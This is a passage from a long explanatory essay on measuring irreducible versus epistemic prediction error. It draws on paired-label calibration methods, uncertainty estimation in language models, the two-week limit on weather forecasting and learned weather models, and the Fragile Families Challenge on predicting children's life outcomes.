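To use this, Johnson and colleagues train a model on questions that each have two independent answers. The model predicts the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. They compare showing the model the first answer to letting a student look at a classmate's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

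The researchers don't have to collect real answers to a new question. They compute the model's probability for an answer, then insert that answer as if an expert had given it and compute the probability again. For the unknown coin, inserting heads raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5, or 0.68. Multiplying the original probability by the increase gives the variance, 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. For a fair coin, the probability stays at 0.5, so the variance is zero.

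If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones, over all cases it treats alike. For example, if the model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of them must have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

Pairs can also be used to measure the excess loss of a model that isn't calibrated. Suppose the model predicts q and the clinic could observe two independent outcomes, Y₁ and Y₂, for the same appointment. If the true probability is p, the average of (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) is (p − q)², because the random parts of the two outcomes are independent and cancel out. For the overconfident model that predicted 0.9 when the truth was 0.7, the average would be 0.04, its excess squared error. This calculation needs no assumption about how the probabilities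 vary between patients. Johnson and colleagues use it to construct intervals for true probabilities, which Barber's result shows is impossible when each case has only one outcome.

### Tests with images, digits and hidden dangers

In an experiment with real answers, Johnson and colleagues trained networks on pairs of annotators' labels for the CIFAR-10H photographs. They compared each method's estimate of its own squared gap with the actual value, measured against all of each image's labels. The best network trained on pairs estimated 0.054, and the actual value was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 from the disagreement among its members, but the actual value was 0.053.

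The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The ensemble's actual gap nearly tripled, to 0.148, but its estimate was still 0.014. The network trained on pairs estimated a gap of 0.153, and the actual gap was 0.150.

They also tried the method on text, with a small transformer that had to make true statements about digits of π. Suppose that for a digit it hasn't learned, the model gives "It's even" and "It's odd" a probability of 0.5 each. After seeing an expert say "It's even", it should repeat that with a probability near 1. For a digit it knows is 6, it might give "It's even" and "It's a 6" a probability of 0.5 each, and seeing the expert say one of them wouldn't change these probabilities. The entropy of the model's initial prediction is one bit in both cases, but the ratio of a statement's probability before seeing the expert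 say it to its probability afterward is about 0.5 for the unknown digit and 1 for the known one. For a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average of this ratio.

The limit usually held for the first 3,000 digits. Discarding statements with a suspicious ratio left fewer false statements than several other filters did. However, the ratio was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally reached about 10,000 when the generated text was malformed. Calibrating a model over all possible pairs of sentences is much harder than calibrating it over pairs of image labels.

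A third experiment used a grid game in which experts cross a frozen lake and avoid an unsafe patch. The model could see the patch only half the time. When it couldn't, the method rejected routes across the ice, because watching one expert would have revealed where the next would walk. Yet the error was irreducible by definition, since nobody with the model's view could have known the safe route. The pairs measure the gap relative to what both experts knew, so the information set depends on how the answers are collected as well as on the model's input.

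### How many answers are enough

Two answers per question are enough to estimate irreducible error under squared error, but not under log loss. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) worked out what more answers provide in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. In their example, a model gives every X-ray in a large group a 50% chance that the patient will need a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is necessary and half that it isn't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases. With two, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

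A higher-order predictor outputs a mixture of probabilities. For the ambiguous scans, it should put all its weight on 50%, and for the clear ones that it can't tell apart, it should put half on 0% and half on 100%. It is higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture. The average entropy of the mixture's members then equals the average irreducible log loss over those cases. For the coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, this is 0.500 nats out of a total of 0.693, and the other 0.193 nats are epistemic.

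The guarantee holds for any form of data, but it applies to the group, not to each member. If the model can't distinguish a blurry scan from a clear one, it gives both the same estimate, which may be wrong for each.

With k independent answers per case, one can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ over a group. The irreducible squared error is the average of p − p², so two answers per case are enough to estimate it. No fixed number of these averages determines the entropy exactly, because entropy contains logarithms. In a made-up example, 64% of the coins in a bag are fair, 18% always land heads and 18% always land tails. The probability that a random coin lands heads twice is 0.34, the same as for the bag of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, but the irreducible log loss is 0.444 nats instead of 0.500. Three tosses per coin would not distinguish the bags either, but four would, because the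 probability of four heads is 0.220 for the bag with fair coins and 0.206 for the other.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove that a limited number of answers per case is enough to approximate the entropy well. In their bound for yes-or-no outcomes, halving the permitted error takes about 2.6 times as many answers.

Their procedure can start from an ordinary classifier. It groups images with similar predictions, collects several labels for each image, and uses the observed label shares as the mixture for the whole group. On CIFAR-10H, more labels per image made the estimates of irreducible uncertainty more accurate, and the improvement was significant beyond two labels. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty for their level of aleatoric uncertainty mainly showed objects at odd angles or closely cropped. People recognised these easily, and a better model presumably could too. The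 images with the least were mostly poor pictures, but they also included a clear-looking one of a cat in someone's arms that still divided the annotators.

This is difficult to apply to single tokens. The paper's bound on the number of examples grows with the number of ways the answers can combine. Two labels from ten classes can combine in 55 ways, but two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can combine in about 1.25 billion. A long passage also usually has only one recorded continuation. A larger model could generate as many continuations as needed, and the paper suggests taking repeated answers from a large model when training a small one to imitate it. But the guarantee would then apply to the large model's probabilities, so gaps in its knowledge would look like noise.

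### Extensions since 2025

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the use of pairs to numerical predictions. It trains a model on two independent values for each input and measures epistemic uncertainty by the correlation between the model's two predictions. The same model can estimate only the total uncertainty if it is trained on single outcomes.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a check called epistemic calibration that works with single outcomes. It applies to models that output a distribution over probabilities. Among all cases given the same distribution, the outcome's frequency must match the distribution's mean. This can expose errors that cancel out when we pool all cases with the same mean. But it doesn't test whether the spread is right, so a model would pass if it gave every coin in the bag of 0.2 and 0.8 coins a probability of exactly 0.5, with no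 spread.

Most recent methods for language models work without repeated human answers or a larger model. *TokUR* (2025) makes copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, then splits each token's entropy by treating the copies as an ensemble. The copies are likely to share the original model's gaps in knowledge.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) estimate epistemic uncertainty from how strongly a token's probability responds to small changes in the weights. They tested five models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, on two sets of problems. A simple classifier used how uncertainty changed as the model worked through a problem to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its AUC was as high as 0.807 on school mathematics, but on logic problems it was close to guessing for two of the models. The classifier needs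 correct answers for training, but no reference model. Its success doesn't show that the method correctly separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because it predicts errors whether or not a better model could have avoided them. The epistemic measure was slightly less useful for predicting errors than the aleatoric ones.

Questions with several valid answers are a more direct test. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that current methods work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. We would expect this if the methods measure total uncertainty, which equals epistemic uncertainty only when there is no other kind. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found errors in both directions. Having several correct answers raised every method's uncertainty score, as if the model lacked knowledge. When a question was underspecified,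 models often settled on one interpretation, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for questions they got wrong.

One response is to examine the possible meanings of a question instead of its answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that an ambiguity can go unnoticed when different readings lead to the same answer, while a model that lacks knowledge can give varying answers to a clear question. Methods that generated only clarifications of the question detected ambiguity better and with far less output. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that an earlier method of this kind called such uncertainty aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking the user. A system that can ask has a larger potential information set, as the clinic did once it could send text messages.

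All methods that start from tokens with high entropy also miss errors that a model makes confidently. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the average token entropy was practically zero in 32 of 35 pairings of a small model with a dataset, whether or not the answers were right. Sampling several complete answers and checking whether they agreed worked better. *Uncovering Confident Failures* notes that this check also fails if a model repeats the same wrong answer, and adds a comparison with other models of similar size.

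The study of small models passed the questions with conflicting answers to a second model. Accuracy rose by 26% on average when the second model was a strong one from another family, but by only 3% when it was a weaker one from the same family as the first. Someone who had tried only the weaker model could have concluded that almost none of the remaining errors were avoidable.

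## Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

Each day's weather happens only once, just as a long passage of text has only one recorded continuation. But unlike text or the course of a child's life, the atmosphere follows physical equations that meteorologists largely know. They can therefore run a simulation twice from slightly different starting conditions and see how long the two versions stay alike.

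### Why better measurements gain only limited time

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however small the error in the initial measurements. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and then spread to them. If forecast errors instead doubled every day, there would be no limit, because halving the initial error would always gain another day.

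Using a simplified model, Lorenz estimated that cumulus clouds are predictable about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. Reducing measurement errors would not extend these times. The equations are deterministic, but he proposed that an observer could not tell such a system from a random one. Meteorologists often call this the butterfly effect.

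A scaling argument in lecture slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, shows why the gain is finite. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller features, and E(k) the energy of the wind at that scale. The argument assumes that errors take a time proportional to

k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

to spread from features of one size to features twice as large. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), this time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2), so it gets shorter for smaller features whenever p is less than 3.

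For features smaller than about 400 km, p is roughly 5/3 in the real atmosphere, so each step takes 63% as long as the next larger one. Suppose errors take 10 hours to spread from 200 km features to 400 km features. They would take 6.3 hours to spread from 100 to 200 km, 4.0 hours from 50 to 100 km, and so on. Even with infinitely many steps, the total is 10/(1 − 0.63), or 27 hours. If p were 3, every step would take 10 hours, so finer measurements would always gain more time.

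### Practical and intrinsic limits

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much forecasts could still improve. It distinguishes the practical limit, which is how far ahead people can forecast with today's observations and models, from the intrinsic limit, which would remain with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect knowledge of the starting state.

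Forecasters often measure skill using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and observed departures of this height from normal, and usually consider a forecast useful if the correlation is at least 0.6. By that standard, the best forecasts were useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days three decades earlier.

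Researchers can estimate the intrinsic limit with a twin experiment. They run one model twice from almost identical states and time how long the runs take to differ as much as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. Both runs use the same model, so model error can't cause the difference between them. The estimate will still be wrong if errors grow differently in the model than in the real atmosphere.

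Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's operational model, which had a 9 km grid. They ran twenty 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date, ten forecasts had starting errors as large as those in real forecasts, and ten had errors a tenth as large. They also ran one pair of forecasts on an American model with a 3 km grid. Reducing the starting errors to a tenth extended the useful range by up to five days, to about 15 days. In a Penn State press release, Fuqing Zhang put the limit at about two weeks on average.

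One example is a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, which ECMWF's model failed to predict 15 days ahead. A second run, with a tiny change to the starting state, predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures turned out to be near normal. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the first one differed from the actual weather.

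Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, objected that the experiments did not properly account for model error. In their 2020 response, Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that the intrinsic limit assumes a perfect model by definition. They describe the growth of errors with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

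where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, a is the ordinary growth rate, and b is growth that would occur even if the starting error were zero. They interpret b mainly as error spreading up from small scales. The table shows how much b matters, using made-up rates of a = 0.5 per day and b = 0 or 0.001 per day.

| Starting error, as a share of the maximum | Days until the error reaches half its maximum, b = 0 | The same, b = 0.001 |
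|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.01% | 18.4 | 12.3 |
| 0.0001% | 27.6 | 12.4 |
| Zero | Unlimited | 12.4 |

Sun and colleagues agree that better measurements alone would not gain the full five days, because models must also improve. They add that the estimated limit could change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km and fully resolve the rising air in clouds.

### Learned models and the missing butterfly

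Learned weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. They take much less computing power to run than physics-based models and are often more accurate.

*Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared the learned model Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model. With starting errors as large as today's, the two models gave broadly similar results. With errors a thousandth as large, ICON's errors grew extremely fast at first, but Pangu's did not. Relying on Pangu would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. This flaw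 makes little difference to current forecasts because measurement errors are still large enough to make the butterfly effect comparatively negligible (Sidik, 2023, *AI meets its match*).

In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the comparison with six learned models. They used ten sizes of starting error, from 100% to 0.1% of today's, and measured how long the differences between runs took to reach a quarter of their maximum energy. In ICON, reducing the starting error lengthened the predictable range at a steady rate until the error was about 10% of today's. Selz, Riemer and Craig had found the same threshold using 12 real cases in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather* (2022). Below that threshold, the gains shrank, and the predictable range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

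For Pangu and another learned model, Aurora, the range never levelled off. For GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, it levelled off at about 15 days. That limit looks realistic, but it came from rounding errors in the graphics processors, which added noise that soon outweighed the tiny starting errors. The noise was spread fairly evenly over the map, whereas ICON's errors grew mostly where it was raining. On an ordinary processor, GraphCast's limit rose to 17 days. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, had a limit of about 17 days on a graphics processor and no limit on an ordinary one.

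Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to errors in the training data. These reconstructions of past weather differ from the truth by far more than the tiny errors that set off the butterfly effect, so a network trained on them has no examples of how such tiny errors grow. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the missing effect to the data's coarse resolution, which leaves out the small, fast processes that make errors grow quickly.

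To test this, they trained networks on a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The data contained no measurement errors, but networks given only the slow variables at long intervals still failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like it, but were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables.

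Pangu showed the same trade-off. It consists of four networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues used only the one-hour network, small errors grew rapidly, much as in ICON. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network.

As with the clinic's records, leaving out detail can't have lowered the irreducible error, so the networks with more complete data must have had more excess loss. The one-hour network's poor range is therefore weak evidence of how predictable the weather is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its fast error growth is the real butterfly effect, and they note that the network produced small-scale variation that ERA5 hardly contains.

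Newer models that generate many possible forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on one starting date. Errors spread to larger scales over time in all four. At a scale of about 400 km, however, three models started with differences already close to their maximum, so the test could not show early growth. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, started with much smaller differences, but they did not grow quickly.

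### Fitting the starting state to later weather

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They trace the figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent twin experiments had already put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

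Because GraphCast is a neural network, researchers can calculate how a small change to any part of the starting state would affect the forecast error. Vonich and Hakim started a forecast from ERA5, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this 100 times for a two-day forecast, then kept adjusting as they extended the forecast three days at a time.

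They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, fitting each starting state to the next 14 days. The error on day ten fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to the next 32 days. These forecasts remained useful, with a correlation of at least 0.6, for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

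No forecaster could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the starting states required data on the later weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. They define the limit of predictability as the time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. Using later weather can be legitimate, since it is evidence of what the atmosphere was like earlier. If the adjusted states are closer to the truth, we can learn something about the intrinsic limit from the experiment.

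But hindsight can also produce a good fit when nothing is predictable. Someone who has seen ten coin tosses and tries 5,000 seeds in a random number generator has a 99% chance of finding one that reproduces all ten, but that seed won't help predict the eleventh. GraphCast's starting state contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers. This is only 1.6% of the numbers in the 32 days of weather to be reproduced, but the weather changes little from one six-hour step to the next, so much of the information in those numbers is repeated.

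The forecasts fitted to 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, although the fit had not used the weather after day 14. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any adjustment that makes GraphCast's weather right on day 14 will improve the following days, even if the starting state was unrealistic. A new forecast started on day 14 would be better than an old one for the same reason.

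A stronger test is to give the adjusted starting states to a different model. On day four, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu's by only 21%, and Pangu's improvement was smaller on other days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because Pangu can't use all the adjusted inputs. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average of all the adjustments to ERA5, which is the kind of correction a forecaster could learn from past cases. This correction reduced GraphCast's error by only 1–2% over 30 days.

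### Adjusting the model instead

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim directly tested what the fitting corrects. They left the starting state unchanged and instead fitted a separate small correction to GraphCast's weights for each of 36 dates in 2017. This reduced the model's loss over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. Even a correction with 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% as many as the model has, cut the error on day ten by 71%.

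A good fit to later weather therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting state and weights together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu's forecast. With this check, the changes to the starting state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without it. The improvement in Pangu's forecast rose from 14% to 21%.

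Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws, or from overfitting. Even the remaining 31% may not be a real correction to the starting state. Compensating for flaws that the two models share could also improve Pangu's forecasts, and those forecasts were also scored against the later weather. Allowing a different correction to the weights for each day reduced the loss by 87%, but made overfitting more likely. Vonich and Hakim write that this result "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day forecasts as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

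The dispute is partly about which models to trust. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question. In their 2025 paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. If so, the missing butterfly effect would not necessarily be a flaw. A twin experiment can't settle this, because it shows how errors grow in a model, not in the atmosphere. Useful forecasts three or four weeks ahead would be much better evidence for a longer limit, provided their starting states were estimated without any later observations. Vonich and Hakim don't yet have a way to find such states.

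## Predicting how children's lives turn out

Meteorologists can test how predictable the weather is by simulating the same week twice, but nobody has equations for simulating a childhood. To find out how predictable children's lives are, social scientists have instead asked many teams to predict the same outcomes from the same data. If every team does badly, the data may lack the necessary information, or all the teams may have failed to find it.

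### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born around 2000 in large US cities, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. By age 9, they were also interviewing the child and a teacher. They visited homes, tested vocabulary and reading, and recorded height and weight.

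*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition based on this study. In 2017, the organizers had data from a new round of interviews, held when the children were 15, that outside researchers had not yet seen. They gave participants 12,942 variables covering birth to age nine for each of 4,242 families, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The participants had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. This is easier than forecasting a nine-year-old's outcomes in real life, because the participants could learn from other children of the same generation who had already turned 15.

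The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them on families whose outcomes no team had seen. The score, held-out R², is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of predicting the training average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts only as well as that average scores 0. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best score for each outcome.

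| Outcome at age 15 | Best held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship, from 11 questions about problems such as going hungry | 0.23 |
| Child's grade point average (GPA), from 1 to 4 | 0.19 |
| Child's "grit", or perseverance, from four questions | 0.06 |
| Eviction of the family | 0.05 |
| Job training for the main caregiver | 0.05 |
| Layoff of the main caregiver | 0.03 |

Predicting the average GPA for every child gives a typical error of about 0.65 grade points. The best model reduced this to about 0.59.

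The best models were also only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables, which itself did better than many of the other entries. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age nine.

The scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are harder to interpret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), which reanalyses them, reports that 21% of caregivers in the training data had been laid off and 23% had had job training, but only 6% of families had faced eviction. Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities can give a low R² for a rare event. Suppose half of all families had a 12% risk of eviction and the other half had none. Someone who knew exactly which families were at risk would get an R² of only 0.06, although that knowledge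 would be very useful to a housing charity.

### Why the teams' agreement proves no limit

In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik said he had wanted so many participants because, if he had tried alone and failed, people could have blamed his skills or his choice of method. If hundreds of researchers fail, he said, "then maybe it is just not possible."

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Most teams did well on the same children and badly on the same others, typically those with unusually high or low grades.

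This is weaker evidence of a limit than it sounds, because models whose predictions stay close to the average would produce much of the same pattern anyway. If a model with an R² of 0.19 is calibrated, its predictions have only 19% of the variance of the actual grades. The average squared distance between two such sets of predictions can be at most four times that, or 76% of the variance in grades, and only if one set is high wherever the other is low. The best entry's average squared distance from the actual grades was 81% of that variance. So the predictions of any two calibrated models this weak would be closer to each other than to the actual grades, however much they differed.

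Salganik and colleagues also tried combining the entries, which hardly improved the predictions. This is better evidence, because if two models had each scored 0.19 by using unrelated information, the average of their predictions would have scored about 0.29. So the teams had probably found mostly the same information.

Better predictions may still have been possible. All the teams had the same variables and the same training families, and only 1,165 of those families had a recorded GPA. Every team would have missed a pattern too complicated to learn from 1,165 children, just as the language models trained on cellular automata failed to learn rule 30.

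Salganik speculated only that no method would do much better "with these data and this task". He doubted that adding one more variable, or even another 13,000, would make a big difference, but he was less sure about adding more families. Sara McLanahan, who led the original study, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

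### Interviews with 40 families

Some of the organisers went back to the families to find out why the predictions had failed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. The researchers focused on GPA and used the predictions of the competition's most accurate model.

The researchers mostly chose children whose grades were much higher or much lower than predicted, but included some whose grades were close to the prediction. They left out the training families, since a model can fit those too well. To cover the whole range of predictions, they divided the children into three groups by predicted GPA and chose some from each. The families came from three cities, so that the researchers could notice local conditions that the families might take for granted.

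Two researchers conducted each interview. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation. The second interviewer knew them and asked follow-up questions at the end. The interviews covered the child's life up to age nine, from nine to 15, and after 15.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into learning error, their name for excess loss, and irreducible error, which here is the variation in grades among children with identical records. They identified three sources of irreducible error from the interviews.

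**Events after age nine.** Bella had a happy childhood with two working parents, and the model predicted a GPA of 3.06. Her father then died unexpectedly, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. Her mother became depressed, and Bella had little parental support. Her actual GPA was 1.50, and she eventually dropped out of high school.

Some of these events were much smaller. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could supervise him. In the term the study measured, he worked in the basement and often played video games. He reported a GPA of 1.75, but the prediction was 3.15. His mother then banned him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered. His average over several years would probably have been closer to the prediction, so some of this error came from using one term's grades as the outcome.

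When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. But an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. They later remodelled their basement so that she and her mother could move in. Lola's GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Nobody recorded all this help, but a survey could have asked about it before she was nine.

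At age nine, Hennessey had to say how close she felt to her mother. The course slides *Predicting life outcomes* reproduce the four options: extremely close, quite close, fairly close and not very close. She chose the last one. In her interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Because the answer options were so coarse, the model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant. It predicted a GPA of 2.71, but she got 1.25.

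These stories show how children with identical records can get different grades, but they are weaker evidence about what caused any one child's grades. People can usually find a reason for a surprising result if they look for one afterward, and many children do well in school after losing a parent. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may explain the errors. To estimate how much a more detailed survey would help, researchers would also have to count how often children with similar experiences got the grades the model predicted.

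The interviews also gave no sign that adding a few missing questions would have made the predictions much better. The influences that mattered were often peculiar to one child. For example, a wealthy family from another state had mentored one boy, and another boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement because the boy loved fitness.

### Too many variables for too few families

Adding a question about every such circumstance would reduce the irreducible error, but would make the model harder to learn. With 37 yes-or-no questions, there are about 137 billion possible combinations of answers, which is more than common estimates of the number of people who have ever lived. The Challenge had 12,942 variables, and most possible combinations of answers never occurred. A model has to guess how children with those combinations would do from data on children who are only partly similar.

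Experts can simplify the problem by ruling out some patterns in advance. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and assumes that they affect grades only singly or in pairs. That would still leave 1,000 single effects and 499,500 pairwise effects to estimate. Methods that set most of these effects to zero help, but they can't be expected to identify which ones matter from data on a few thousand families.

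A much smaller example shows that extra flexibility can make predictions worse. *Predicting life outcomes* compares three regressions that predict people's income from the previous generation's. The simplest had a squared error of 0.439 on new cases, and adding race and sex reduced it to 0.437. The third regression used the same variables as the second but allowed their effects to depend on each other, and its error was 0.477. The third could represent any relationship the second could, so its extra error was all learning error.

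More families should therefore reduce the total error, whereas more variables may raise or lower it.

Lundberg and colleagues do not estimate how much of the Challenge's error was of each kind, but we can make a rough guess for the four-variable regression. If it has about ten coefficients, estimating them from 1,165 children should increase the squared error by only about 1%. As long as straight lines fit reasonably well, almost all the remaining error is irreducible for someone who knows only those four facts. We have no comparable argument for someone who knows all 12,942 variables, and researchers can't build a lookup table like the one for the Zurich lotteries because practically no two families have the same record. The small gain from the extra variables could mean that they contain little more information, or that there were too few children to learn from.

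### Whether such error deserves the name "irreducible"

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to how social scientists discuss these results. They argue that error is irreducible only for a given set of information, and that no one can know whether a prediction has reached the highest possible accuracy. Outcomes that are hard to predict from today's surveys might be easy to predict in the future. They worry that the current way of discussing the results will lead people to conclude that better predictions can never help anyone.

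They propose dividing the current prediction's error into four parts. The first is the error that researchers could remove by choosing and measuring the features perfectly. The second is the error they could then remove by training on perfectly measured outcomes, and the third is the error they could then remove by replacing the model with the true relationship between features and outcome. The fourth part, aleatoric error, is whatever remains. They illustrate these steps with a made-up child.

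| Prediction | GPA |
|---|---|
| Current model with the survey's answers | 3.0 |
| With ideal features | 2.6 |
| Also trained on perfectly measured grades | 2.5 |
| True relationship, with ideal features | 2.3 |
| Child's actual GPA | 2.0 |

Of the total error of 1.0, 0.4 comes from the features, 0.1 from the recorded grades used in training, and 0.2 from the model. Yan and Rahal count these three parts as epistemic and the remaining 0.3 as aleatoric. For another child, some of the steps might go in the opposite direction.

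In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, much of the 0.4 would be irreducible, because a better model with the same survey answers could not remove it. This includes the error that comes from Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights with her mother. The two teams therefore disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Lundberg and colleagues also say that irreducible error depends on the task and that changing the task can reduce it.

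Events such as the death of Bella's father are harder to classify. Yan and Rahal imagine a perfect, possibly infinite, set of features but don't say how early someone would have to measure them. They do accept that aleatoric error depends on the time horizon, since it is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than in the third election from now. By that reasoning, at least some of the error from later events is aleatoric for anyone making a prediction when the child is nine.

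Their decomposition is a useful list of things to improve, but nobody can fill it in for a real child. Only the first and last rows of the table are observable, and the rows between them require features and models that don't exist. A school or welfare agency that has to decide now also needs to know what it can predict from the records it has. Lundberg and colleagues' definition is more practical for that purpose, as long as nobody mistakes a limit on predicting from one survey for a limit on predicting lives in general.

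### What a benchmark would have to establish

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) examine which conclusions the Challenge can support. They borrow from the theory of psychological testing, where a test score supports a conclusion only if further assumptions hold. They take the strongest possible conclusion, that life outcomes are inherently hard to predict, and break the argument for it into steps.

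First, the scores must hold for other families like those in the study. This is well supported, because nobody could train on the held-out outcomes. The ranking of the teams was less reliable. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the test families, the winner for GPA changed more than half the time, but this matters little when all the scores are low.

The results must also hold for other data and for life outcomes in general. Researchers have found low accuracy when predicting reoffending, individual mortality and long-term unemployment. But the families in the Challenge were poorer and faced more uncertainty than the average American family, and adolescence is volatile. Other outcomes have proved more predictable. Zheng and Cheng (2025) studied people in their 40s and reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages, although total income and employment status remained hard to predict. Perdomo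 and colleagues (2025) reported high accuracy in predicting which students would drop out.

To get from a low score to a limit on prediction, Freiesleben and Zezulka require two more conditions:

- The models must be diverse enough, and the data large enough, for the best model to come close to the Bayes-optimal one.
- Missing features or a badly defined outcome must not be the reason for the low score.

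The first condition is enough for a claim about the Challenge's own variables. The 160 teams covered the main methods of the time, but there were few families relative to the number of variables, so the condition is only partly met. A claim about life outcomes themselves also needs the second condition, and Lola's and Hennessey's stories are evidence that it is not met.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the strong conclusion but accept a narrower one, that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young people and marginalised groups. They also note that officials who wrongly believe outcomes are unpredictable may give up on targeting help that would have worked, while those who expect too much accuracy may send help to the wrong people.

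### What richer data have added

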